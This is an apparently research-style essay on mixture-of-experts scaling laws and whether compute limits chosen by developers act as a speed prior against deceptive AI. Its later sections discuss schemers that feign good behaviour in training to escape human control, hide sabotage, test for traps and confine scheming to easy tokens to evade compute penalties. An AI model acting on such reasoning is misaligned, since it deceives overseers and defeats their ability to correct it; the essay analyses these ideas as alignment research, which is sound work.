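Two artificial tasks gave matching results. In one, models memorised phone books that pair five-letter names with eight-digit numbers. The largest book a model could learn depended on its total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the other, models trained on a million examples wrote out the shortest path between two points in new graphs with 50 vertices. Accuracy depended on active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

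### Dense and expert models of equal size

Jelassi and colleagues then trained dense and expert models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text, and a second set of models on mathematics. The expert models had 8 to 64 experts per layer, or 256 in one case, and used two of them for each token. With the same total number of parameters, expert models matched dense ones on tests of world knowledge while using far fewer active parameters, but they did worse on commonsense and maths tests.

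*Mixture of Parrots* also compared models that predicted held-out text equally well, and found that the expert models were better than the dense ones at world knowledge and about as good at commonsense and maths. This seems to contradict Nakamura and colleagues, who found that more active compute gives better reasoning at equal loss. The amount of data per parameter may explain the difference. The largest models in *Mixture of Parrots* had 2.1 billion parameters and about 30 training tokens per parameter. None of them entered the range where Nakamura's maths scores fell.

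The two papers also classify HellaSwag differently, Nakamura and colleagues as a memory test and Jelassi and colleagues as a commonsense reasoning test. In the larger sweep, performance on HellaSwag improved with every added expert, as it did on TriviaQA, which suggests that much of what is called commonsense reasoning is recall.

*Mixture of Parrots* also compares accuracy on maths problems from the training data with accuracy on new ones. The expert and dense models were each trained on the training problems once. Above 159 million parameters, the expert models had a larger accuracy gap than dense models of the same total size, which suggests that the expert models had memorised more of their training data.

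### Thousands of experts for the same compute

The sweeps so far stopped at 256 experts. The router's computation makes it hard to go much further. With a width of 512 and 8,192 experts of 64 hidden units each, scoring all the experts takes about ten times as much arithmetic as running the four selected experts.

*MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026) reduces the router's computation by first compressing the token's vector to *r* numbers and scoring the experts from those. Routing then takes computation proportional to $(M + h)r$ instead of $Mh$, where *M* is the number of experts and *h* the width. One experiment kept active FLOPs fixed while cutting *r* from 256 to 16 and using the freed computation for more experts. The number of experts per layer rose from 64 to 8,704, and perplexity after 10 billion training tokens fell from 18.35 to 14.90.

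A second sweep, from 112 to 1,792 experts, lowered perplexity from 19.10 to 17.05. The rest of the design stayed fixed, so scoring the larger pool increased the expert layer's arithmetic by about 70%. The matched comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a larger store keeps helping at constant compute. Li notes that Kimi K2's developers also report gains from higher sparsity with a fixed active budget.

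Wong and colleagues then trained four pairs of models on 40 billion tokens. The two models in each pair had nearly the same active FLOPs, but the one whose router used less compute had five to six times as many parameters.

| Experts per layer | Total parameters | Perplexity | TriviaQA | ARC-Easy (school science) | WinoGrande (commonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 → 1,536 | 0.29 → 1.50 billion | 14.01 → 11.96 | 16.6 → 20.2 | 56.3 → 63.3 | 50.2 → 53.5 |
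| 256 → 1,792 | 0.36 → 1.91 billion | 14.01 → 12.66 | 16.3 → 17.1 | 57.3 → 60.4 | 51.5 → 50.3 |
| 256 → 1,792, wider experts | 0.66 → 3.76 billion | 12.81 → 11.92 | 18.1 → 20.8 | 59.7 → 60.3 | 51.2 → 54.7 |
| 1,024 → 8,192 | 1.27 → 7.92 billion | 12.43 → 11.92 | 21.7 → 22.2 | 60.9 → 61.7 | 53.7 → 51.7 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the extra experts improve knowledge without harming reasoning. The claim about knowledge holds up reasonably well, but the claim about reasoning rests on tests that barely measure it. WinoGrande offers two options, so guessing gives 50%, and none of these models did much better. The comparison includes no multi-step maths. A maths test would have been informative for the largest model, which has only about five training tokens per parameter, well inside the range where Nakamura's maths scores had fallen. Wong and colleagues suspect that the last pair shows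 the smallest gain in perplexity because it needed more data.

### The argument that expert sparsity favours heuristics

These results suggest an argument connecting expert counts to the speed prior. A layer that runs eight experts per token can't fit a computation that needs twelve at once, whether it holds 128 experts or 8,000. A stored fact or narrow rule that takes up part of one expert always fits, and doubling the number of experts doubles the room for them. Training lowers prediction error by whatever means the architecture offers. If each added expert can only hold more facts and rules that take little compute, the model's gains will come increasingly from heuristics.

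Extra experts increase a model's storage capacity much more than its computation per token, which would favour stored answers. This resembles the effect of a speed prior but isn't strictly one, since training doesn't penalise compute. Jelassi and colleagues similarly write that a model can reach the same loss by memorising or by reasoning better, and that the architecture influences which it does.

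A model can tilt towards heuristics, however, either by recalling more or by reasoning less. Suppose a model solves 30 problems in 100 by a general procedure and 10 by recall, and extra experts raise the number solved by recall to 30. Recall now accounts for half of its successes instead of a quarter, but the model reasons as well as before. For anyone worried about (or hoping for) a network that doesn't search, what matters is a fall in the number solved by the general procedure.

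### Whether the benchmarks measure search

One reply is that these experiments are weak evidence about general-purpose reasoning, because grade-school maths problems don't require search or planning. Someone who has seen enough of them can solve a new one by filling in a familiar template. *RAZOR* (2026), a study of removing experts from reasoning models, points out that benchmarks score the final answer, not whether the steps towards it were correct.

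This criticism is fair, but it weakens the evidence on both sides. A model's GSM8K score could drop because it lost some templates, or hold steady even though it lost some ability to plan. The shortest-path task comes closest to testing search, since the model had to find routes through new graphs. Extra experts gave limited improvements on that task. This is consistent with search ability depending on a model's width and active compute, and staying about the same as its stored knowledge grows.

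### Reasoning over many tokens

Another reply comes from models in use. Qwen3-30B-A3B still solved 79% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition after Lv and colleagues trained it to skip half its expert slots. The cap applies to each token separately, so total compute grows with the length of the solution, and each token can build on earlier ones. The bound from *Mixture of Parrots* also stops being a limit here, because a model that can write out intermediate steps can list the source's neighbours and check them one at a time.

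Nakamura's experiments don't really test this reply. The models wrote at most 1,024 tokens per solution, and none of the 128 independent attempts could use the results of another. But the success of Qwen3 shows only that an expert model can reason well. None of these studies compared it with a denser model that had the same training and wrote equally long solutions.

*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes cutting Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model, from 256 experts per layer to 64. On programming problems, the smaller model often failed to finish its solutions and repeated the same text until it reached the token limit. This may not mean that long reasoning needs the extra experts, because the study presents small trained corrections to the remaining experts as a remedy. If these corrections are enough, the removed experts didn't contain the ability, and the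 remaining ones only needed to adjust to their absence. The model was also compressed to two bits per parameter, which may have made it more fragile.

### Knowledge added without displacing reasoning

The remaining reply is that extra experts add knowledge but don't affect reasoning. Removing whole experts can test this, because it reduces the total number of parameters while each token still uses the same number of experts of the same size. If the extra experts mainly store knowledge, removing them should damage recall before reasoning.

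Removing experts often weakens factual recall. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that removing half the experts with the pruning method REAP preserved performance on text-generation tasks but reduced it on question answering. The two models tested kept 86% and 67% of their question-answering performance. A biomedical study, *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), found that removing about half the experts raised one model's hallucination rate from 20.1% to 44.7%, while standard measures of summary quality hardly changed.

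*When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to find the energy of a charge near a grounded metal sphere. The model used the right technique both before and after pruning, but the pruned version left out a factor of one half, which comes from knowing how a grounded conductor behaves. This is only one problem, and the missing factor could be an ordinary mistake.

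Pruning is an imprecise way to study what experts do. The methods choose which experts to remove by running the model on sample texts, and if those texts contain a lot of code or maths, they tend to keep the experts that code and maths use. A few experts also matter far more than the rest. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86 and left the model repeating itself, while removing three others changed almost nothing. The three that mattered must do more than store rare facts, because losing them damaged the model's output so broadly.

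Still, this reply has the most support of the three, provided there is enough training data. In *Mixture of Parrots*, mixture-of-experts models that matched dense ones in perplexity knew more and did maths about equally well. In Nakamura's sweep, maths scores rose as experts were added until there were about 20 training tokens per parameter, then fell. The cap on active compute was the same on both sides of the peak, so the cap alone can't explain the fall. A shortage of data for each expert is the likelier cause. Models that used more active compute per token did reach a higher best maths score, however many experts they had.

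## Choosing the architecture for the least compute

Training a full-sized model several times to find the best number of experts is too expensive, so developers train many small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to choose the large one. This selection penalizes compute, whereas gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters during training, does not. According to a 2022 argument, the developers' choice therefore acts as a speed prior.

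### The cost of a training run

A training run takes roughly

$$C \approx 6\, N_{\text{act}}\, D$$

Training takes about $6N_{\text{act}}D$ FLOPs, where $N_{\text{act}}$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Running the model takes about two FLOPs per active parameter per token, and computing the gradients takes about four more. Training a model with 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

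This relation doesn't include the total number of parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses it for expert models, and idle experts add no compute in this relation. With *C* fixed, a developer has to train on fewer tokens to add active parameters, but not to add idle experts.

### Fitting a formula to small models

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. For dense models, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) used one term that shrinks as the model grows, another that shrinks as the data grow, and a constant. Abnar and colleagues added two terms for sparsity. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, also took account of the size of the experts and fitted the result to runs from a set of roughly 150 models:

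$$L = \frac{8.462}{N^{0.1048}} + \frac{88.32}{D^{0.2070}} + \frac{0.1828}{(1-S)^{0.1249}} + \frac{0.7123}{(1-S)^{0.5567}\, N^{0.1702}\, G^{0.9513}} + 0.3129$$

*N* is the total number of parameters, and *S* is the share of them that stay idle on a token. *G* measures how finely the developers divide the experts. At *G* = 4, each expert has a quarter of the hidden units of an ordinary feed-forward block. The fit adjusts the ten exponents and coefficients and the constant to bring the predictions as close as possible to the measured losses. Sarkar and colleagues kept the largest tenth of the models out of the fit, and the typical error on those models was 0.008.

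To choose a model, a developer fixes *C* and looks for the lowest *L*. The table covers part of that search. Every model in it has 1 billion active parameters, 50 billion training tokens and *G* = 4, so each takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train.

| Idle share of parameters | Total parameters | Size term | Two sparsity terms together | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 billion | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.96 |
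| 80% | 5 billion | 0.81 | 0.23 | 1.90 |
| 95% | 20 billion | 0.70 | 0.28 | 1.84 |
| 98% | 50 billion | 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.82 |

Extra idle parameters lower the size term faster than they raise the sparsity terms, so the sparsest model is best. The fitted total is more reliable than its split into terms, because the data determine only two of the fitted numbers individually, the exponents of *D* and *G*. Sarkar and colleagues found that the best sparsity at every budget they tried was the highest their data covered. They don't expect the trend to continue to *S* = 1, where the sparsity terms grow without limit.

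A cap on total parameters changes the answer, because a sparser model of the same total size uses less compute per token. Abnar and colleagues found that each capped size has a best sparsity, which falls as training compute grows. A developer who has more training compute but can't store more experts therefore does better to activate more of them per token.

Earlier scaling laws were more cautious about expert models. Clark and colleagues (2022) trained every model on the same amount of text and concluded that expert models lose their advantage beyond a certain size. Zoph and colleagues (2022) found that the gains fall off sharply after 256 experts. Ludziejewski, Krajewski and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of text and reported that smaller experts were always better. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points out that most of these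 studies kept attention and the dense layers fixed. Those studies could therefore only find the best experts for a given surrounding network.

### Efficiency Leverage

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, of the Chinese company Ant Group, asked how large a dense model an expert model can replace. They define Efficiency Leverage as

$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}}$$

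where the two costs are what each kind of model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means that the expert model gets there with half the compute.

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In one series they kept the compute per token constant and increased the pool from 2 to 256 experts, which reduced the share of experts running on each token from 100% to 0.8%. The lowest share gave the lowest loss at every budget. Dividing the same parameters into smaller experts helped up to a point and then hurt, which contradicts the 2024 result. The best expert size was larger when routing was uneven. Tian and colleagues also found that expert models learned more slowly at first and needed more text. They think Clark's finding arose because a fixed dataset leaves these models undertrained.

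Their law for leverage combines the active share *A*, the budget *C* and the fineness *G* of the experts (here twice the model's width divided by an expert's hidden units):

$$EL = (A + 0.0163)^{\,1.23 \,-\, 0.0761 \log_{10} C \,-\, 0.117 \log_2 G \,+\, 0.0167 (\log_2 G)^2}$$

Tian and colleagues don't state the bases of their logarithms, but these bases reproduce their reported results. For *A* = 3.1%, *G* = 12 and a budget of 10²² FLOPs, the exponent is −0.65 and the leverage is 0.0473 to the power −0.65, or about 7.2. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the same design has a leverage of 4.6. Because of the constant 0.0163, the leverage at 10²² FLOPs can't exceed about 14, however many idle experts a developer adds.

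Ling-mini-beta, a model built to test the law, has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion per token. Each expert layer has 384 routed experts, 12 of which run for each token, and one shared expert. The model was trained on the same trillion tokens as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, so the dense model needed about 7.2 times the compute.

The two finished with almost the same loss. Tian and colleagues write in one place that the expert model ended lower and in another that it nearly matched the dense one, and the gap was about 0.01 either way. The expert model averaged 45.5 on 34 tests against 44.0, but the average hides large differences:

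| Test | Dense, 6.1 billion | Ling-mini-beta, 0.85 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| BBH (hard reasoning puzzles) | 48.0 | 35.7 |

So the claim of a sevenfold saving in compute rests on one pair of models that have matching loss but differ by 12 points or more on some tests. A law fitted to loss can't predict such differences, or show whether the model that uses a seventh of the compute reaches its answers in the same way as the other.

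### Results from 2026

Besides testing shared experts, *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues) varied the number and size of experts separately. With active compute held equal, loss kept falling as the ratio of stored to active expert parameters rose to 128, the highest tested. To check whether splitting alone explained the gains, they divided a dense block into small pieces that all ran on every token. This made predictions worse, so the benefit came from the idle parameters.

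Their smallest models, with 10 and 20 million active parameters, did not beat dense models in any configuration. When the 10-million models were trained on 20 times as much text, and the 20-million models on 5 times as much, they behaved roughly like the larger ones. This fits Tian's explanation, and it suggests that a developer with a small budget may do best with a dense model.

The advantage of sparsity also grows with scale in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLaDA MoE v2* that running a smaller share of the experts generally lowered the loss, and by more at larger compute budgets. At the smallest budgets, the second-sparsest design was slightly better than the sparsest.

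Compute also has to go to attention. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best ratio of expert FLOPs to attention FLOPs rises with the compute budget, and rises more slowly in sparser models. Its formula implies that ten times the compute should raise the ratio by about 60% when half the experts run and by about a third when 5% do. Tuning this ratio may help only a little, since Tian and colleagues changed attention's share from 20% to 50% with little effect on loss.

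The benefit of idle experts is smaller in mathematical theory than in these experiments. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) proves a worst-case bound in which the error depends on active parameters, plus a penalty for the number of ways to route tokens. This penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of experts. Any further benefit has to come from how real routers specialise, which the proof leaves out.

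### Cluster time and the cost of use

Developers rent chips by the hour, and a FLOP can take longer in one model than in another. Sparse models send more data between chips, and small experts use each chip inefficiently. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that on 512 GPUs, their sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per FLOP as their densest. They then searched for the lowest predicted loss that a given cluster could reach in a given time.

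For 256 GPUs and 20 days, the best architecture had 96 experts per layer, two of them active, and 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion. It would perform 1.23 × 10²³ FLOPs, while a denser design would perform 1.94 × 10²³ in the same time but end with a higher loss. Across different cluster sizes and run lengths, the best share of inactive parameters stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%. The hardware therefore set an upper limit on useful sparsity, which the loss formula alone had not.

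The 20-day prediction should be treated with some caution because it extrapolates about 150 times beyond the largest run in the fit. Sarkar and colleagues trained four of the designs, with up to 250 billion parameters, and the designs ranked as predicted in how efficiently they used the chips. The two sparsest were much closer in loss. One had the lower loss at equal FLOPs for most of the run, and the other had the lower loss at equal chip time, but both margins were about as large as the fluctuations in the curves.

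Running the model after training also takes compute. Each token the model reads or writes takes about 2$N_{\text{act}}$ FLOPs, a third of what a training token takes. A model trained on a trillion tokens will therefore have used more compute in operation than in training after three trillion tokens, which a service handling a billion tokens an hour would reach in about four months. Abnar and colleagues note that sparser designs also use less compute at this stage, because the best design for a given training budget has fewer active parameters the sparser it is. However, sparser designs need more memory. Ling-mini-beta needs nearly three times as much as the dense model it replaces.

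*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) gives a procedure for choosing an architecture within these limits. The developer first makes the model as large as memory allows, because total parameters alone explained 92.6% of the variation in performance, while active parameters alone explained 64.1%. The developer then raises the number of experts per token until the inference budget runs out. The procedure therefore uses all the compute the budget allows, even when less would be enough.

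### A speed prior applied by developers

In the 2022 post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, Yonadav Shavit claims that developers supply a speed prior even though gradient descent can't change how long a network runs. In Shavit's account, developers fix the amount of computation per sample, and the network trains as though it will always have that amount. Developers then choose the amount again, perhaps changing it, and the process repeats. They have a reason to keep the amount low because, with a finite total budget, doubling it halves the number of samples.

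In the scaling laws fitted by Tian and colleagues, the best mixture-of-experts model for a training budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs uses about a third less compute per token than the best dense model, so it trains on about 1.5 times as many tokens.

The author worries about a system that pursues its own goal and behaves well in training only to avoid correction. One version has a very simple goal and works out what the developers want on every input. An honest system stores that information instead, which makes its description longer but saves time. The author proposes that developers start with very little computation per sample and raise it slowly until the network performs well. At that point, the limit allows the honest system but not the slower deceptive one.

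Suppose the task takes ten steps and working out the developers' wishes takes four more. If developers raise the limit one step at a time, they stop at ten, and the deceptive system doesn't fit because it needs fourteen. If they go from eight steps to sixteen, both systems fit, and the choice depends on the simplicity prior, which the author says favors the deceptive one. The method therefore depends on raising the limit in increments smaller than the extra time deception takes, and nobody knows how long that is.

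Developers look for the lowest loss they can reach with their compute budget, rather than the least compute that works. The best amount of compute per token rises with that budget. For every tenfold increase in the budget, it rises by a factor of about 3.2 in the fits by Tian and colleagues and about 3.0 in those by Zhu and colleagues. A larger budget would therefore leave more compute per token for the slower system.

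The author also concedes that the saving disappears if a system can carry memory from one sample to the next, because it can then work out the developers' wishes once and reuse the answer. A commenter questioned the whole comparison because it assumes that training can produce a general search procedure that works with any goal, and nobody knows how to train one.

### The double-descent objection

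The post quotes Hubinger's argument that a strong speed prior would make models generalise badly. The argument rests on double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as models grow, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can only just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. If larger models are slower, choosing the fastest model that fits the data means choosing the one at the peak. The author replies that some moderate amount of speed pressure probably does little harm.

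Hubinger's step from size to speed is open to objection. The standard double-descent experiments vary a network's width, the number of units in each layer. A network twice as wide does about four times the arithmetic, but it has the same number of layers and so takes the same number of sequential steps. If "speed" means sequential steps, as it does in the story of the system that has to work out its developers' wishes, these experiments don't vary it. They count against a speed prior only if speed means FLOPs.

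Expert models weaken even that version. Hubinger calls model size a reasonably good proxy for speed because a larger dense model always needs more computation, but idle experts add parameters with almost no extra computation. If two layers each run two experts, one with 64 experts has 16 times the expert parameters of one with four, for almost the same arithmetic. Developers can therefore cut active compute and still store far more parameters than the network uses at once.

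The peak may not matter much for current language models. Ling-mini-beta was trained on 57 tokens per parameter, so it probably fell well short of fitting its data exactly. A smaller model would do worse in that regime because it can store less.

### Six bits

The outer choice may push in the right direction and still be too coarse to do much. Since each bit of selection halves the candidates, a developer who compares 64 configurations and keeps the best applies

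$$\log_2 64 = 6 \text{ bits}$$

of selection. The grid that Sarkar and colleagues searched for the 256-GPU cluster had 6 × 5 × 13 × 4 = 1,560 combinations before they excluded any, which makes 10.6 bits. Doubling the number of candidates adds one more.

Gradient descent does far more selection than the choice of architecture. The winning design for that cluster would train on 1.42 trillion tokens, about 2.1 million at a time, or about 680,000 steps. Each step can adjust about 330 billion parameters, so the run makes around 2 × 10¹⁷ separate adjustments. These can't be counted as bits of selection, because many are tiny or undo one another, so a small example gives a fairer comparison. The models in *Mixture of Parrots* memorised phone books, and a random eight-digit number contains log₂ 10⁸ = 26.6 bits. Learning one entry therefore takes more than four times as much selection as choosing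 among 64 architectures, which takes 6 bits. Ten generations of models, with ten bits of choice in each, would add up to 100 bits, less than the information in four phone numbers.

Bits also limit what developers can achieve by picking the best of several trained models. If each training run has probability *p* of producing a trait, and developers train *n* models and keep one, the chance that it has the trait is at most *np*, however they choose. With 64 models, a one-in-a-million trait has at most a 64-in-a-million chance of appearing in the one they keep.

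A limit on compute, however, changes *p* itself rather than picking. Cutting the experts per token from eight to four is a one-bit choice if those are the only two options, but it rules out every setting of the parameters that relies on eight experts at once in a layer. So the 2022 proposal could still work. If deception really needed many more sequential steps than honesty, a few well-chosen bits would exclude it.

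Developers can therefore choose the number of layers, the compute per token and the number of stored parameters, which rules out any computation that doesn't fit. Because they judge candidates mostly by average loss, they have chosen models with many experts that sit idle on any given token, which help recall more dependably than reasoning. They can't choose between two algorithms that fit the same architecture and reach the same loss. If one network looks up an answer in a stored table and another works it out, both run the same experts, and the developer measures the same compute and loss for each. To reward the shorter computation, the developer would have to train a smaller model and find that it does as well. That comparison judges everything the network has learned together, and the smaller model's limit applies equally to predicting the word "the" and the last digit of a long multiplication.

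## What rarely used computation costs

Shrinking a model limits everything it computes. Some hope that a speed prior would discourage deception by penalizing a much smaller amount of computation, the few extra steps that a deceptive model takes and an honest one doesn't. The size of that penalty depends on how often the model takes those steps and on whether training penalizes compute at all.

### Ten steps in ten thousand

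In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared honest models with schemers, which behave well in training only so that they can gain power later. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and check whether it is time to escape human control. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage.

In exchange, as in Shavit's argument, the schemer can have a simpler goal, since almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to scheme. The honest model has to store something like "be honest", and Carlsmith estimated an upper limit on how many parameters that takes. He assumed that a model with a trillion parameters represents at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty and uses at most 1% of its parameters for them. One such concept then takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model.

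For the extra reasoning, Carlsmith supposed a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the schemer needs ten steps to decide to behave well, and starts on its task only afterwards, the reasoning takes

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

of the compute. That is a thousand times the share of parameters that the simpler goal saves, so he guessed that the schemer loses more than it gains.

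The saving may be even smaller. A schemer also has to understand honesty, if only to imitate it, so the only extra thing the honest model needs is a pointer to a concept both models already store. Even if there were 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

However, the thousandfold gap between the compute and storage shares comes entirely from assuming that the task stops during the reasoning. In a dense network, every parameter takes about two FLOPs per token, so a computation that uses a given share of the parameters uses the same share of the arithmetic. Ten steps out of 10,000 are equivalent to one layer out of 1,000, and they use 0.1% of the compute only if the rest of that layer does nothing useful in the meantime. If the reasoning occupies a thousandth of the layer's units while the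 others work on the task, it takes 0.0001% of the arithmetic, the same share as storing the concept.

Carlsmith raises this possibility himself. He also doubts that the calculation applies to networks that feed their results back into themselves or keep a memory, and notes that differences this small could be lost among cruder ones, such as when developers stop training. The scaling formula fitted to roughly 150 models in the previous section supports that last doubt. At a trillion parameters, it gives a model 0.1% smaller a loss only about 0.00005 higher, far less than the formula's typical error of 0.008. But a small pressure that always points the same way can add up over hundreds of thousands of training steps, while random variation partly cancels. Carlsmith found no argument of this kind very forceful. He put the chance that standard training of a capable, goal-directed model produces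 a schemer at about 25%.

### When the model runs only what it needs

Carlsmith's network does the same work on every input. Suppose instead that a model spends 10,000 steps on the ordinary work of each token and takes extra steps only when it needs them. This is an invented model, and the numbers are purely illustrative. Let the reasoning take *r* steps on a share *q* of tokens, and let a check of *c* steps run on every token to decide whether to start it. The extra share of compute is

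$$\frac{c + q\,r}{10{,}000}$$

With *r* = 10 and *q* = 1/1,000, the reasoning uses an average of 0.0001% of the compute. A single-step check uses 0.01%, a hundred times as much. The reasoning would use as much compute as the check only if the model ran it on one token in ten.

The check may take more than one step. Carlsmith thinks a capable model could easily notice that scheming serves its goal, but would find it hard to tell a real opportunity from a trap. He compares it to planning a crime in a state where the police watch everyone, control much of what people see and keep setting bait. The model has to check enough to avoid being caught while leaving enough compute for its task. If good traps forced a ten-step check on every token, the total would return to 0.1%. Developers who want scheming to take more compute would therefore gain far more from making the check harder than from making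 the decision longer. Carlsmith suggests better traps and tighter limits on time and compute, but admits that some of these measures come close to using a weaker model.

In a mixture-of-experts model, part of the check for whether to run the extra reasoning may add no computation, because the router already scores every expert on every token, whether or not any expert holds that reasoning. Each score is a single weighted sum of the numbers that represent the token. It can respond to a feature that an earlier layer has computed, such as "this looks like a test", but the model still has to compute that feature.

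### Average and worst-case charges

How strongly training penalises rare reasoning also depends on how it measures compute. An average-case speed prior favours the model with the lowest mean compute over the training inputs, and a worst-case (or "max") speed prior favours the one with the lowest maximum compute on any single input. In the invented model, the rare reasoning uses a hundredth as much compute as the one-step check on average, but ten times as much in the worst case.

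| Extra computation | Added to the average | Added to the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps on every token | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten steps on one token in 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| One-step check on every token | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Check, plus ten steps on one token in 1,000 | 0.0101% | 0.11% |

The worst-case column assumes that all tokens need equal amounts of ordinary work. If they don't, a worst-case penalty can miss extra computation on the easier ones. Suppose the hardest token takes 10,000 steps and an easy one takes 4,000. Ten extra steps on the easy token bring it to 4,010 but leave the maximum unchanged, so they add no penalty. A schemer could therefore avoid the penalty by scheming only on easy tokens. A penalty on average computation would count those extra steps, but the rarer they were, the less it would penalize them.

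Existing networks mostly limit worst-case computation. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger said that machine learning has traditionally capped computation at a limit set by the model's size, rather than favouring models that use less. He thought that written reasoning might introduce something like a penalty on average computation, if training favours the shortest chain of reasoning that solves each problem. He guessed that such a model would be honest on simple inputs, where scheming is wasted effort, but might still be deceptive on inputs that need long reasoning anyway. He did not claim that such a penalty would improve generalisation.

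Rare computation escapes an average price less easily than the table suggests. Let the reasoning reduce the prediction error by *b* on each token where it runs, and let λ be the price of a step. The net gain per token is

$$q\,(b - \lambda r) - \lambda c$$

Rarity shrinks the benefit and the price of the reasoning by the same factor, so it can't make a bad bargain good. Only the check costs the same however rare the reasoning is. If the reasoning is worth 50 steps where it runs, it earns a surplus of 40 steps there, and a one-step check pays for itself only if *q* exceeds 1/40. At one token in 1,000, the model would do better without either. (In a model with a fixed average, like LongCat-Flash, the threshold for running one more expert plays the part of λ.)

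An honest model gets the same training result without a schemer's reasoning, so *b* is zero and the expression is negative for every *q*. A penalty on average computation therefore always pushes against scheming, with a strength proportional to *c* + *qr*. When the reasoning is rare, this is mostly *c*, the computation used by the check.

### A fixed number of experts

Most mixture-of-experts models penalize computation in neither of these ways, because each token uses a fixed number of experts, *k*. Extra reasoning just takes the place of other experts on the tokens that use it. If losing one of the *k* places raises a token's error by Δ, reasoning that takes *m* places on a fraction *q* of tokens raises the average error by about *qm*Δ.

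DeepSeek-V3 has 464 routed-expert slots per token across 58 layers. An expert performs roughly one step, so ten sequential steps take one slot in each of ten layers, or 2.2% of the slots. That is about twenty times Carlsmith's 0.1%, because a real network has far fewer layers than his. If one token in 1,000 uses the reasoning, the average falls to 0.002%. Load balancing complicates this because, as with the calendar rules earlier, the experts holding the reasoning would also have to serve other tokens.

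He, Ding and colleagues (2026) give some idea of Δ in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*. They ran trained models with fewer experts per token than in training and measured average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems.

| Model | Experts per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 (as trained) | 77.9% |
| | 3 | 76.0% |
| | 2 | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 6 (as trained) | 79.7% |
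| | 5 | 73.8% |
| | 4 | 72.1% |
| | 3 | 71.6% |

These models ran with one fewer expert in every layer on every token. If the loss is proportional to the number of tokens affected, removing an expert on one token in 1,000 would lower gpt-oss-20b's score by 0.002 points and the DeepSeek model's by 0.006. These estimates may be too high. In the DeepSeek model, the sixth expert seems to matter more than the fourth or fifth, although the router ranks it last. This would be odd if each expert simply added a little computation, and it suggests that much of the drop came from running the model in a way it was never run in training. The gpt-oss-20b estimate is also uncertain, because most of the 1.9-point drop came from one of the seven tests. The estimates could instead be too low if the affected tokens are critical to a solution, since one wrong digit can make an answer wrong.

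Carlsmith suggests, without putting much weight on it, that a network that reasons its way to good behaviour from a remote goal may do worse than one that spends the same capacity on heuristics for the task. Similarly, someone who loves laying bricks will probably lay them better than someone equally clever who does it only for a distant payday, because the first has many small habits and preferences about bricks. Under a fixed top-k, the schemer's reasoning would displace experts that might have supplied such heuristics.

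### Remembering the conclusion

These calculations all assume that the model works out its strategy afresh each time. A common objection is that a model might reach the conclusion a few times during training, then remember it and recall it when it matters, which would spread the computation over a very long run. The same objection applies to storage. A rule such as "behave well until a certain opportunity appears" would be a tiny part of what a capable model knows, and pressure strong enough to remove it would also remove much of that knowledge.

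Hubinger makes the point about compute in *Musings on the Speed Prior*: if a deceptive model can store its idea of what training rewards, the speed penalty shrinks to the cost of looking it up. If working out the conclusion takes ten steps, the model uses it 1,000 times and each lookup takes one step, the cost per use is

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000} + 1 = 1.01 \text{ steps}$$

instead of ten. Spreading the ten steps over more uses hardly helps after that, because the lookup accounts for nearly all of the cost. And only some of the reasoning can be stored. The conclusion "do well in training" stays the same from day to day, but whether this is a good moment to escape depends on the situation, so the model would have to check that again and again.

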